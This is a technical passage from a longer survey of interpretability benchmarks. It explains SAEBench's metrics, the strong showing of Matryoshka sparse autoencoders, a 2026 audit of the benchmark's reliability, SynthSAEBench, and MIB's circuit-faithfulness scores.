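Here $d$ is the latent's direction, $w$ is the gender probe's weight vector, and the last bracket is the difference in the latent's average strength between the two genders. The researcher sets the latents with the largest absolute scores to zero and tests the first classifier on biographies that include male nurses and female professors. The SCR score is

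$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without the bias. If these are 60%, 78% and 96%, the score is $18/36 = 0.5$, so the ablation repaired half of the damage that the biased data did.

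SCR automates SHIFT, a procedure in which a person reads the latents and decides which are irrelevant to the task. Karvonen and colleagues first replaced the person with a language model, whose judgements agreed only moderately with human labels. Scores with and without the language model correlated at 0.81, so SAEBench omits it. This makes SCR fast, but nobody checks whether the ablated latents are interpretable.

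TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. It trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It then ablates the latents most important to one class and measures the fall in accuracy of every probe. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$. With the signs arranged so that higher is better,

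$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \ne j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If ablating each class's latents costs its own probe 30 percentage points and the other probes 5 on average, the score is 0.25.

SCR and TPP set latents to zero because this is a harder test than steering. Steering pushes a few latents to extreme values, which can change a model's behaviour even if many other latents also carry the concept. Setting latents to zero removes the concept only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it. Karvonen and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that a small set of latents fully captures a concept. Their main results for both tests come from setting 20 latents to zero, about as many as a person could inspect by hand.

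### Two hundred SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They compared seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, P-Annealing (which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training) and Matryoshka. They trained each design with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and with L0 from 20 to 1,000. Every SAE received the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data could not explain differences in scores.

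At 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity when L0 was below 100, and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven. But for L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues elsewhere describe them as only "near best" on sparse probing, so their lead is clear on four. They were ahead by 30–40% on SCR and absorption.

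*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that introduced the design, used SAEBench's tests and comparison SAEs, and gives exact figures for an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to detect one first letter | 1 | 3 |

A researcher who looked only at the first row would have rejected the Matryoshka SAE. Its five wins are not independent evidence, however. SCR and TPP share a method, and both take their texts from the same two collections, biographies and Amazon reviews, which also supply some of the sparse probing tasks. Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote both the benchmark and the Matryoshka paper. The nested design was meant to prevent absorption, so its lead on the absorption test is less surprising than its lead on RAVEL.

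Among the other designs, Karvonen and colleagues found it difficult to tell TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs apart on the new tests, but the plain ReLU SAE was usually the worst.

### How nesting discourages absorption

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has one ordered list of latents, and several starting segments of that list must each reconstruct the activation alone. In the Gemma experiments the segments held the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss adds up their errors:

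$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_s \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_s$ is the reconstruction from the first $s$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of segment sizes. (The full loss has an auxiliary term as well.) The early latents appear in every sum, so they do best by representing general properties that help on many tokens. Later latents can specialise, because the smaller segments do without them.

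This matters in the earlier example, where text about a pig produces the activation $m + p$ and text about any other mammal produces $m$. Suppose the small segment contains only the first latent and the large one contains both. The table gives the squared error over 30 tokens about other mammals and 10 about pigs.

| | One latent per property | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Both latents, all 40 tokens | 0 | 0 |
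| First latent alone, 30 other mammals | 0 | 0 |
| First latent alone, 10 pigs | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| **Total** | **10** | **20** |

With one latent per property, the "mammal" latent is active on a pig, so the small segment misses only $p$. After absorption, that latent is inactive on pigs, and the small segment misses all of $m + p$. Only the first row of this table applies to an ordinary SAE. The two dictionaries tie there, so training for sparsity favours absorption. Nesting counters this by also penalising the small segment's larger error after absorption.

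The lack of absorption also explains the slightly worse reconstruction. A dictionary without absorption uses two latents to represent a pig when one would be enough, which leaves fewer latents for everything else at a fixed L0. The model's predictions worsen less than the variance explained would suggest. At higher L0, feeding the Matryoshka reconstruction back into the model increased its loss about as much as feeding in the BatchTopK reconstruction. Training with five segments took about 50% longer.

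### Larger dictionaries

As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most SAE designs improved on some tests and got worse on others. Scores for loss recovered and autointerp generally rose for every design. Absorption worsened in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split general concepts into narrow ones. The Matryoshka paper has an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that was still active on "Lily".

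SCR could also have fallen because ablating 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues therefore varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, and most designs still got worse as the dictionary grew. ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs improved, but the ReLU SAEs started from the lowest scores, so improvement with size doesn't by itself indicate a good design.

In Gemma Scope, an earlier set of SAEs from Google with up to a million latents, absorption, SCR and TPP also got worse as the dictionaries grew. Those SAEs do not use nesting, so these results don't show whether nesting solves the problem. In Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model may represent professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but the main comparison then rests on a single layer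 of Gemma-2-2B.

### Sparsity and outside baselines

Many of the scores change with L0 regardless of the design. RAVEL and TPP were highest when L0 was above 400, outside the usual range of 20 to 200, and higher L0 also reduced absorption. A new design that activated more latents than its rival could therefore score higher on TPP without being any better. Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers to train each design at several values of L0 from 20 to 200 and compare the whole curves. For general use, they suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, since lower L0 often helps people understand what is active.

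Training details can also make results misleading. In a preliminary version of the benchmark in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training procedure, ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe the first result came from the large number of dead latents in the earlier SAEs.

On several of the tasks, methods that do not use SAEs do better than any SAE, as the supervised method did on RAVEL with 0.87. Karvonen and colleagues kept these tasks so that the suite would cover diverse criteria. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar gap in their artificial activations. Probes trained directly on the activations detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design, again Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. A top score in SAEBench therefore doesn't mean that an SAE is the best method for a task.

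Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. SAEs from the trained model did far better on sparse probing and SCR, only slightly better on autointerp, and worse on TPP. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy and the probes in the random model were less accurate to begin with.

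The tests that need labels cover only a small fraction of each dictionary. Only one of the existing unlearning datasets was suitable for testing Gemma-2-2B, because the model lacked enough knowledge of the material in the others. None of the eight scores captures what a researcher learns by studying latents by hand.

### Choosing without a total score

SAEBench gives no overall score. Karvonen and colleagues argue that any weighting would be arbitrary, because the metrics have different scales and amounts of noise and people want different things from an SAE. In the comparison at an L0 of 40, combining the scores would require deciding how much absorption is worth two percentage points of explained variance. Even a count such as "five of eight" implies a weighting, since it treats all the tests as equally important.

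Users have to weight the tests themselves instead. Someone monitoring a model with a single latent should care most about sparse probing and absorption. Someone replacing activations with reconstructions to study the resulting circuit needs high loss recovered as well. The weighting is only informative if researchers choose it before seeing the results, because with eight tests, three widths and a wide range of L0, almost any design scores best on some test at some setting. For example, the ReLU SAE had the worst loss recovered, but with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 it was the best on single-latent probing.

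### Who uses it

In 2026, Chanin called SAEBench the "de-facto standard" for evaluating SAEs. Its software package, *SAE Bench*, now includes a second version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models trained on model-generated text, computes all its SAE metrics with the suite. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares SAEs on the larger probing test and RAVEL, with five training seeds for each. Users of the same test may choose different settings. For SCR and TPP, the self-consuming study ablates 2 to 100 latents, whereas the original paper ablated 5 to 500.

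Other researchers have also adopted Matryoshka SAEs, the design that did best in SAEBench. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the SAEBench results as a reason to build on the design, but warns that nesting does not remove all the faults of SAEs. Participants in MATS, a research training programme, used leftover computing time to train Matryoshka SAEs on every layer of three Gemma models and released them in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*.

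Gemma Scope 2 is the largest release to use the Matryoshka design. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and some of its SAEs have up to a million latents. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Matryoshka training as one of its state-of-the-art techniques, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives reduced absorption as the reason for using it.

But the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports no SAEBench scores. It evaluates the SAEs on reconstruction against sparsity, how often latents are active, and autointerp, but does not measure absorption. McDougall and colleagues write that "there is no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for SAEs. They also list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with general concepts splitting into narrow ones.

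## The 2026 audit of SAEBench

In May 2026 Chanin tested whether SAEBench's scores distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. He criticizes the benchmark as one of its 15 authors, alongside Karvonen and colleagues.

A good score should have certain properties whatever a model's true features turn out to be. Chanin requires five:

- The score rises with the SAE's true quality, wherever that quality is known.
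- It improves as training goes on.
- It stays the same when a researcher scores the same SAE again with another random seed.
- It separates different SAEs by much more than it fluctuates from one point in training to the next.
- It ranks SAEs in the same order when a researcher changes a setting that shouldn't matter.

No single set of SAEs can test all five, so he ran three separate tests. The tests cover sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, autointerp and sae-probes, which is the suite's larger second version of sparse probing. He left out absorption because it measures one fault rather than overall quality, and unlearning because it requires chat models.

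### Scoring one SAE five times

For the first test, Chanin took a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and scored it five times with different seeds. The seed determines, for example, which 1,000 latents autointerp samples. The SAE never changed, so any difference between the runs was noise.

From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores he calculated a minimum reliable difference. This is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that passes a significance test at the 95% level:

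$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores contain noise. The factor $t$ would be 1.96 if the size of the noise were known exactly, but it is 2.78 because five runs give only a rough estimate.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
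| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs on sae-probes with five latents and gets 0.803 and 0.798. The standard deviation for this setting is 0.002, which makes the minimum reliable difference 0.008, so the gap of 0.005 is too small to be reliable. If the SAEs were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear roughly 15% of the time. Scoring each SAE five times and comparing the averages would lower the threshold to about 0.003, so a 0.005 gap between the averages would be reliable.

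The thresholds of 0.004 and 0.086 exaggerate the difference between sae-probes and SCR, because sae-probes scores span a smaller range. In one of the audit's side experiments, an SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes and a trained SAE scored 0.881. On SCR with ten latents ablated, the random SAE scored about 0 and the trained one 0.21. The minimum reliable difference is a few percent of the available range for sae-probes and about a sixth of it for SCR. TPP is worse, since its threshold with 50 latents ablated is nearly as large as the score.

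RAVEL's low noise comes partly from averaging. Its Cause score has a threshold of 0.075 and its Isolation score is almost as noisy, but when one goes up the other goes down, so their average changes little.

Chanin repeated the exercise on three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B, and found a similar pattern. The thresholds account only for noise in the scoring. Two training runs of the same design produce different dictionaries, so a researcher who claims that one design is better than another also has to rule out that variation.

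### Following SAEs through training

The second test used SAEs that Chanin trained himself on Gemma-2-2B. He made four of them deliberately very different, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with an L0 of either 50 or 100. He saved 28 snapshots of each over 1.5 billion training tokens.

When he ablated 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on. Whether training appeared to improve TPP depended on the number of latents ablated. The score rose in all four SAEs when he ablated ten or fewer, and fell in all four when he ablated 50 or more. With ten latents ablated, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

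A falling score shows a fault in the metric only if the SAE is really improving. The training loss favours absorption, so an SAE might get worse at isolating concepts while its reconstruction gets better. Absorption would not explain the TPP result, because it spreads a concept over more latents and so should hurt the score most when few latents are ablated. It is harder to rule out for SCR with ten latents, which fell in the BatchTopK SAEs but not in the Matryoshka SAEs, whose design resists absorption. Chanin didn't measure absorption in these SAEs, so whether it caused the fall in SCR remains open.

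For each score, he also divided the spread across the four SAEs by the fluctuation between snapshots. The ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 1.8 for autointerp and about 1 for RAVEL's Cause score. At a ratio of 1, choosing the better SAE from a single snapshot is close to guessing. Reconstruction error had an advantage because doubling the number of active latents changes it directly.

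Researchers more often compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested segments each training step used, with three seeds per variant. For each of 34 scores he split the variance into three parts and calculated the share that came from the choice of variant:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

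In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. It exceeded 0.20 for only 7 of the 34 scores. Four of these were basic statistics that need no benchmark: reconstruction error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of latents that are ever active. The first three measure almost the same thing. The other three scores were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. For sparse probing with one latent, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues concentrated on, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

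For nine scores, each of the three seeds produced a different best variant. Random rankings would also give three different winners 38% of the time, and Chanin treats the result only as an illustration.

The scores also produced different rankings of the SAEs. The rank correlation between pairs of scores averaged 0.44 among the four very different SAEs and 0.08 among the four similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, sparse probing with one latent correlated negatively (−0.4) with sparse probing with ten.

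The four Matryoshka variants may be equally good in every respect except reconstruction. If so, a sound score shouldn't separate them, and their rankings would be random. The experiment therefore can't show that the scores missed a real difference. But it shows that if a researcher trains each variant once and reports a winner, the random seed probably determined which variant won.

### Chess and Othello

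A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, and detecting this requires a known answer to compare it with. In an early attempt to supply one, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on small language models that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*). These models see only lists of moves, but earlier studies had found that they track the board position, which researchers can work out exactly. In chess, 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 properties, such as "there is a knight on f3".

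They defined two scores. Coverage finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of properties, and $\phi_{i,t}$ counts latent $i$ as active when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. Board reconstruction uses only latents that identify a property with at least 95% precision, and measures how well those latents together recover the whole board.

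The two can differ widely. Suppose 200 positions have a knight on f3, and one latent is active on 80 of them and nowhere else. It has no false positives but misses 60% of the cases, so its F1 is only 0.57. If other latents cover the remaining 120 positions, also without false positives, the board reconstruction is still perfect.

| | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
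|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the board, but their individual latents usually didn't match single properties. SAEs with 8,192 latents did better than SAEs with 4,096 on both of the newer scores, although the older ones, L0 and loss recovered, hardly distinguished them.

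The researchers knew the state of the board in this setting but not how the models represented it. They chose which properties to test, and the models represented many of these relative to the player whose turn it was, such as "my king" rather than "the white king". A low coverage score may therefore mean that the SAE failed or that the model represents the board using different properties.

### Artificial activations with 16,384 features

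Chanin and Garriga-Alonso removed this ambiguity in SynthSAEBench by doing without a model and fixing the features in advance. Each of the 16,384 features is a direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. A program builds one activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random set of active features. The most common is active on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on 0.05%, and some features tend to occur together.
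2. It enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings exclude each other. "Pig", for example, would require "mammal" and rule out "dog".
3. It draws a strength $c_i$ for each remaining feature, and makes a child stronger when its parent is strong.
4. It adds the directions up, along with a constant $b$:

$$x = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

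About 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, on the assumption that this is also true of SAEs trained on real models.

Two scores compare an SAE's latents with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match the features' directions, using the same calculation that Song and colleagues used to compare two runs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles and checks whether the two are active on the same samples. When an SAE activates too many latents, the false alarms lower F1, but MCC can stay high.

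This revealed a design that reconstructs well but learns the features poorly. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained the most variance of the five designs tested but did badly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its dictionary got worse, because it was using the accidental overlap to reconstruct the input. Matryoshka SAEs had mediocre reconstruction and the best dictionaries, the same pattern as in SAEBench.

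The resemblance to results on language models is the main evidence that the artificial data are realistic enough to be useful. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and that real networks may contain phenomena they did not think to include. The assumptions can affect which design scores best. When they made feature strengths vary much more, the plain ReLU SAE had the highest MCC.

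They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails on data built to suit SAEs is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This argument works well for SAEs but less well for the scores in the audit. Someone has to invent an artificial version of each test, and bad results may come from how the test was adapted rather than from the test itself.

### Scores compared with the true dictionary

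For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He added a perfect SAE whose directions were the 4,096 most frequent features and whose latents always had the right strengths. He then built artificial versions of three of SAEBench's metrics. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, and a TPP task might be to separate four siblings in a tree. He couldn't include autointerp, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real model to intervene on.

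The table gives the rank correlation between MCC and the scores for SCR and TPP over the 35 trained SAEs. A good score should have a high correlation in the first two rows and a low one in the last.

| Latents ablated | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features the SAEs could learn | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAEs to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

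With 500 latents ablated, SCR tended to give worse dictionaries higher scores. With ten, it correlated reasonably well with dictionary quality, but the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept with one or two latents, so ablating ten also destroys information the classifier needs. TPP with ten latents was almost unrelated to dictionary quality, and it tracked quality more closely on the features these SAEs were too small to represent.

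Sparse probing did better. On single features, its correlation with MCC was 0.70 with one latent and 0.49 with 16. On features too rare to learn, the correlation with one latent was close to zero, as it should be. But with 16 latents the test saturates. Almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't distinguish a fairly good dictionary from a much better one.

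Chanin repeated the comparison on three variations of the artificial data. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which he counts against SCR. But sparse probing's correlation ranged from 1.00 to 0.00 in the same experiment, and he attributes the zero to an irregular relation between MCC and sparsity in that variation rather than to the test. Each variation had only five trained SAEs and one seed for the tasks, so these figures are weak evidence against either test.

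### Which tests to keep

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. He considers sae-probes the most reliable test because it fits probes more carefully and uses 113 datasets, compared with two each for SCR and TPP. He wants the other tests to adopt its datasets and fitting method.

One of his side experiments complicates this advice. He shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. This makes an SAE useless for reconstruction or steering.

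| | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents ablated | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The test he recommends most can't detect the damage, because it looks only at when latents are active. Autointerp has the same limitation, which is why some of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored well on it. Sparse probing probably tracked MCC in the artificial data because ordinary training improves an SAE's encoder and decoder together. Someone who drops SCR and TPP therefore needs another test that depends on the decoder directions. RAVEL is the obvious choice, as it had little noise and separated the similar SAEs, but SAEBench's version runs only on Gemma-2-2B.

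The audit doesn't overturn SAEBench's best-known result, the lead of Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues ablated 20 latents in their main comparison, and SCR still correlated positively with MCC at that setting. The noise Chanin measured at 20 latents implies a minimum reliable difference of about 12% of the SCR score, well below the 30–40% lead that Karvonen and colleagues reported. TPP gives much less support, because its minimum reliable difference at 20 latents was larger than the score. Matryoshka SAEs also came first in SynthSAEBench, whose ranking doesn't depend on either test. However, neither SCR nor TPP can reliably detect small improvements to the design at 20 latents.

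The evidence on training comes from one layer of one language model, and the long runs had a single seed each, because every SAE took about 12 hours to train on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. Scoring all the snapshots took another 500 to 650 hours. Few groups have the compute to train several seeds of every variant, so using less noisy tests is more attractive than repeating noisy ones.

SAEBench's other authors do not appear to have published a reply. According to SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the software will continue to change, but its maintainers keep a frozen version that reproduces the original results, including those for SCR and TPP. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, another 2026 study, proposes a safeguard that would suit many of these scores. The safeguard is to report every measure of agreement between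 runs beside the value that random dictionaries would get. In experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of that random value.

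## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, compares methods for finding the parts of a language model responsible for a given task, whereas SAEBench scores dictionaries. MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find components and connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on the task. In the causal-variable track, a researcher names an intermediate value that the model might compute, such as the carried digit in an addition, and the method has to find where in the activations the model stores it.

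Both tracks use the same four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The colour questions contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so they test only whether the model can pick the right letter. The causal-variable track adds RAVEL, which SAEBench also uses to test changing one fact about a city. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues focused on model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of a skill the model lacks.

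### Fixed inputs and hidden test data

Circuit scores depend heavily on the choice of ablation, so Mueller and colleagues standardized it. Each prompt has assigned counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of the prompt with a different right answer. To test a circuit, the benchmark's software patches everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual. These activations push the model towards the other answer, but a good circuit keeps the model close to its original output.

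Each task has training data, validation data and two test sets, one public and one private. Researchers upload their circuits or trained mappings to a public leaderboard, which scores them on the private set so that nobody can tune a method to the final test. For the Mary and John sentences, the private set also contains names and objects that don't appear in the training data or the public test set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition that used the benchmark, reports that the Mary and John task has 10,000 training examples and 1,000 in each test set, while the colour task has only 110 training examples and 50 in each test set. With 50 questions, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so small gaps between methods on the colour task mean little.

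### Two scores for a circuit

MIB starts from the faithfulness ratio $f$. A method doesn't submit one circuit but a series of them, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 50%. Plotting $f$ against the share of edges $k$ gives a curve, and the benchmark computes two areas from it:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and the best value is 0.

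A curve with three points shows how they differ. The empty circuit has $f = 0$ and the full model has $f = 1$ by definition, so only the value of $f$ for the circuit with half the edges can vary. The table joins the points by averaging neighbouring values, and each pair covers half of the horizontal axis.

| $f$ of the half-size circuit | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.05 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 |
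| 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |

The circuit in the top row does the task better than the model and has the best CPR, but the circuit that matches the model has the best CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding what makes the model succeed, and CMD to describing everything the model does on the task.

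The bottom row helps interpret real results. Random circuits have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 across MIB's models and tasks, about what a method would get if its circuits reproduced nothing until they contained most of the model. On the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5, random circuits score 0.72, while the EAP-IG-activations method scores 0.01.

A method can do very well on both metrics, but not with the same circuits. On the Mary and John task in Gemma-2, a related method, EAP-IG-inputs, has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If $f$ averages about 3 for one set of circuits, it can't also stay within 0.04 of 1 on average for the same set. A method that scores every edge can build different circuits from those scores. It keeps the edges that help most when the aim is a high CPR, and those with the largest effects in either direction when the aim is a low CMD. The two numbers then measure the quality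 of the edge scores rather than of any single circuit.

Both areas also give little weight to small circuits. Five of the nine required sizes are 2% of the edges or less, so they cover only a fiftieth of the axis. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% and perfect from 2% onwards would still have a CMD of about 0.015. A low CMD therefore shows that a method ranks edges well overall, but not that it finds a circuit small enough for a person to study.

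Some methods select whole components or single neurons instead of edges, and MIB converts these into a common measure of size:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. If a component has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit keeps a quarter of its neurons, the component counts as 25 edges.

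### Estimating the effect of an edge

The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch each edge in turn, measure how much the model's preference for the right answer changes, and keep the edges with the largest effects. This needs a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. The researcher runs the model once on the original prompt and once on the counterfactual, then computes gradients, which measure how sensitive the result $m$ is to a tiny change in each component's input. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimated effect is

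$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \,\nabla_v\, m$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient at the input of $v$. One set of gradients covers every edge in the model. Applied to edges, the technique is called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

The estimate assumes that the result changes in a straight line between the two prompts, which is often false. The variants with IG (integrated gradients) in their names average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. EAP-IG-inputs moves the model's input step by step from one prompt to the other, and EAP-IG-activations does the same with activations inside the network.

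These methods approximate patching every edge exactly, using less compute, but they can score better than exact patching. On the Mary and John task, exact patching has an excellent CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.02 and even plain attribution patching scores 0.15.

Exact patching measures what happens when one edge is missing and everything else works. In a circuit, nearly everything else is missing. Suppose that edges A and B carry the same information and either is enough, while edge C makes a small separate contribution:

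$$m = 3\min(1,\, a + b) + 0.1\,c$$

Each signal is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The table shows how much of the result each method attributes to each edge.

| | Edge A | Edge B | Edge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, all signals moved together | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still there. A researcher who could keep only one edge and trusted the exact effects would choose C and get a result of 0.1, although A alone gives 3. Integrated gradients find A and B because they weaken both signals at once. For half of the path, $a$ and $b$ are both below one half, so changing either one changes the result.

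This kind of redundancy, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, may partly explain why exact patching does so badly on Qwen. But plain attribution patching would also miss A and B, and it scores much better on Qwen, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. The failure is a good reason to test several models, because exact patching would have looked like one of the best methods if GPT-2 small had been the only model tested.

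### InterpBench: a model with a known circuit

CMD measures whether a circuit behaves like the model, but many different circuits may do so. MIB therefore also tests methods on a model from InterpBench, a collection of models with known circuits.

The metric here is AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Suppose the two true edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other edges score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a true edge with another edge. The true edge scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

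| | AUROC on the known circuit | CMD on GPT-2, Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, edges replaced by averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, edges replaced by counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

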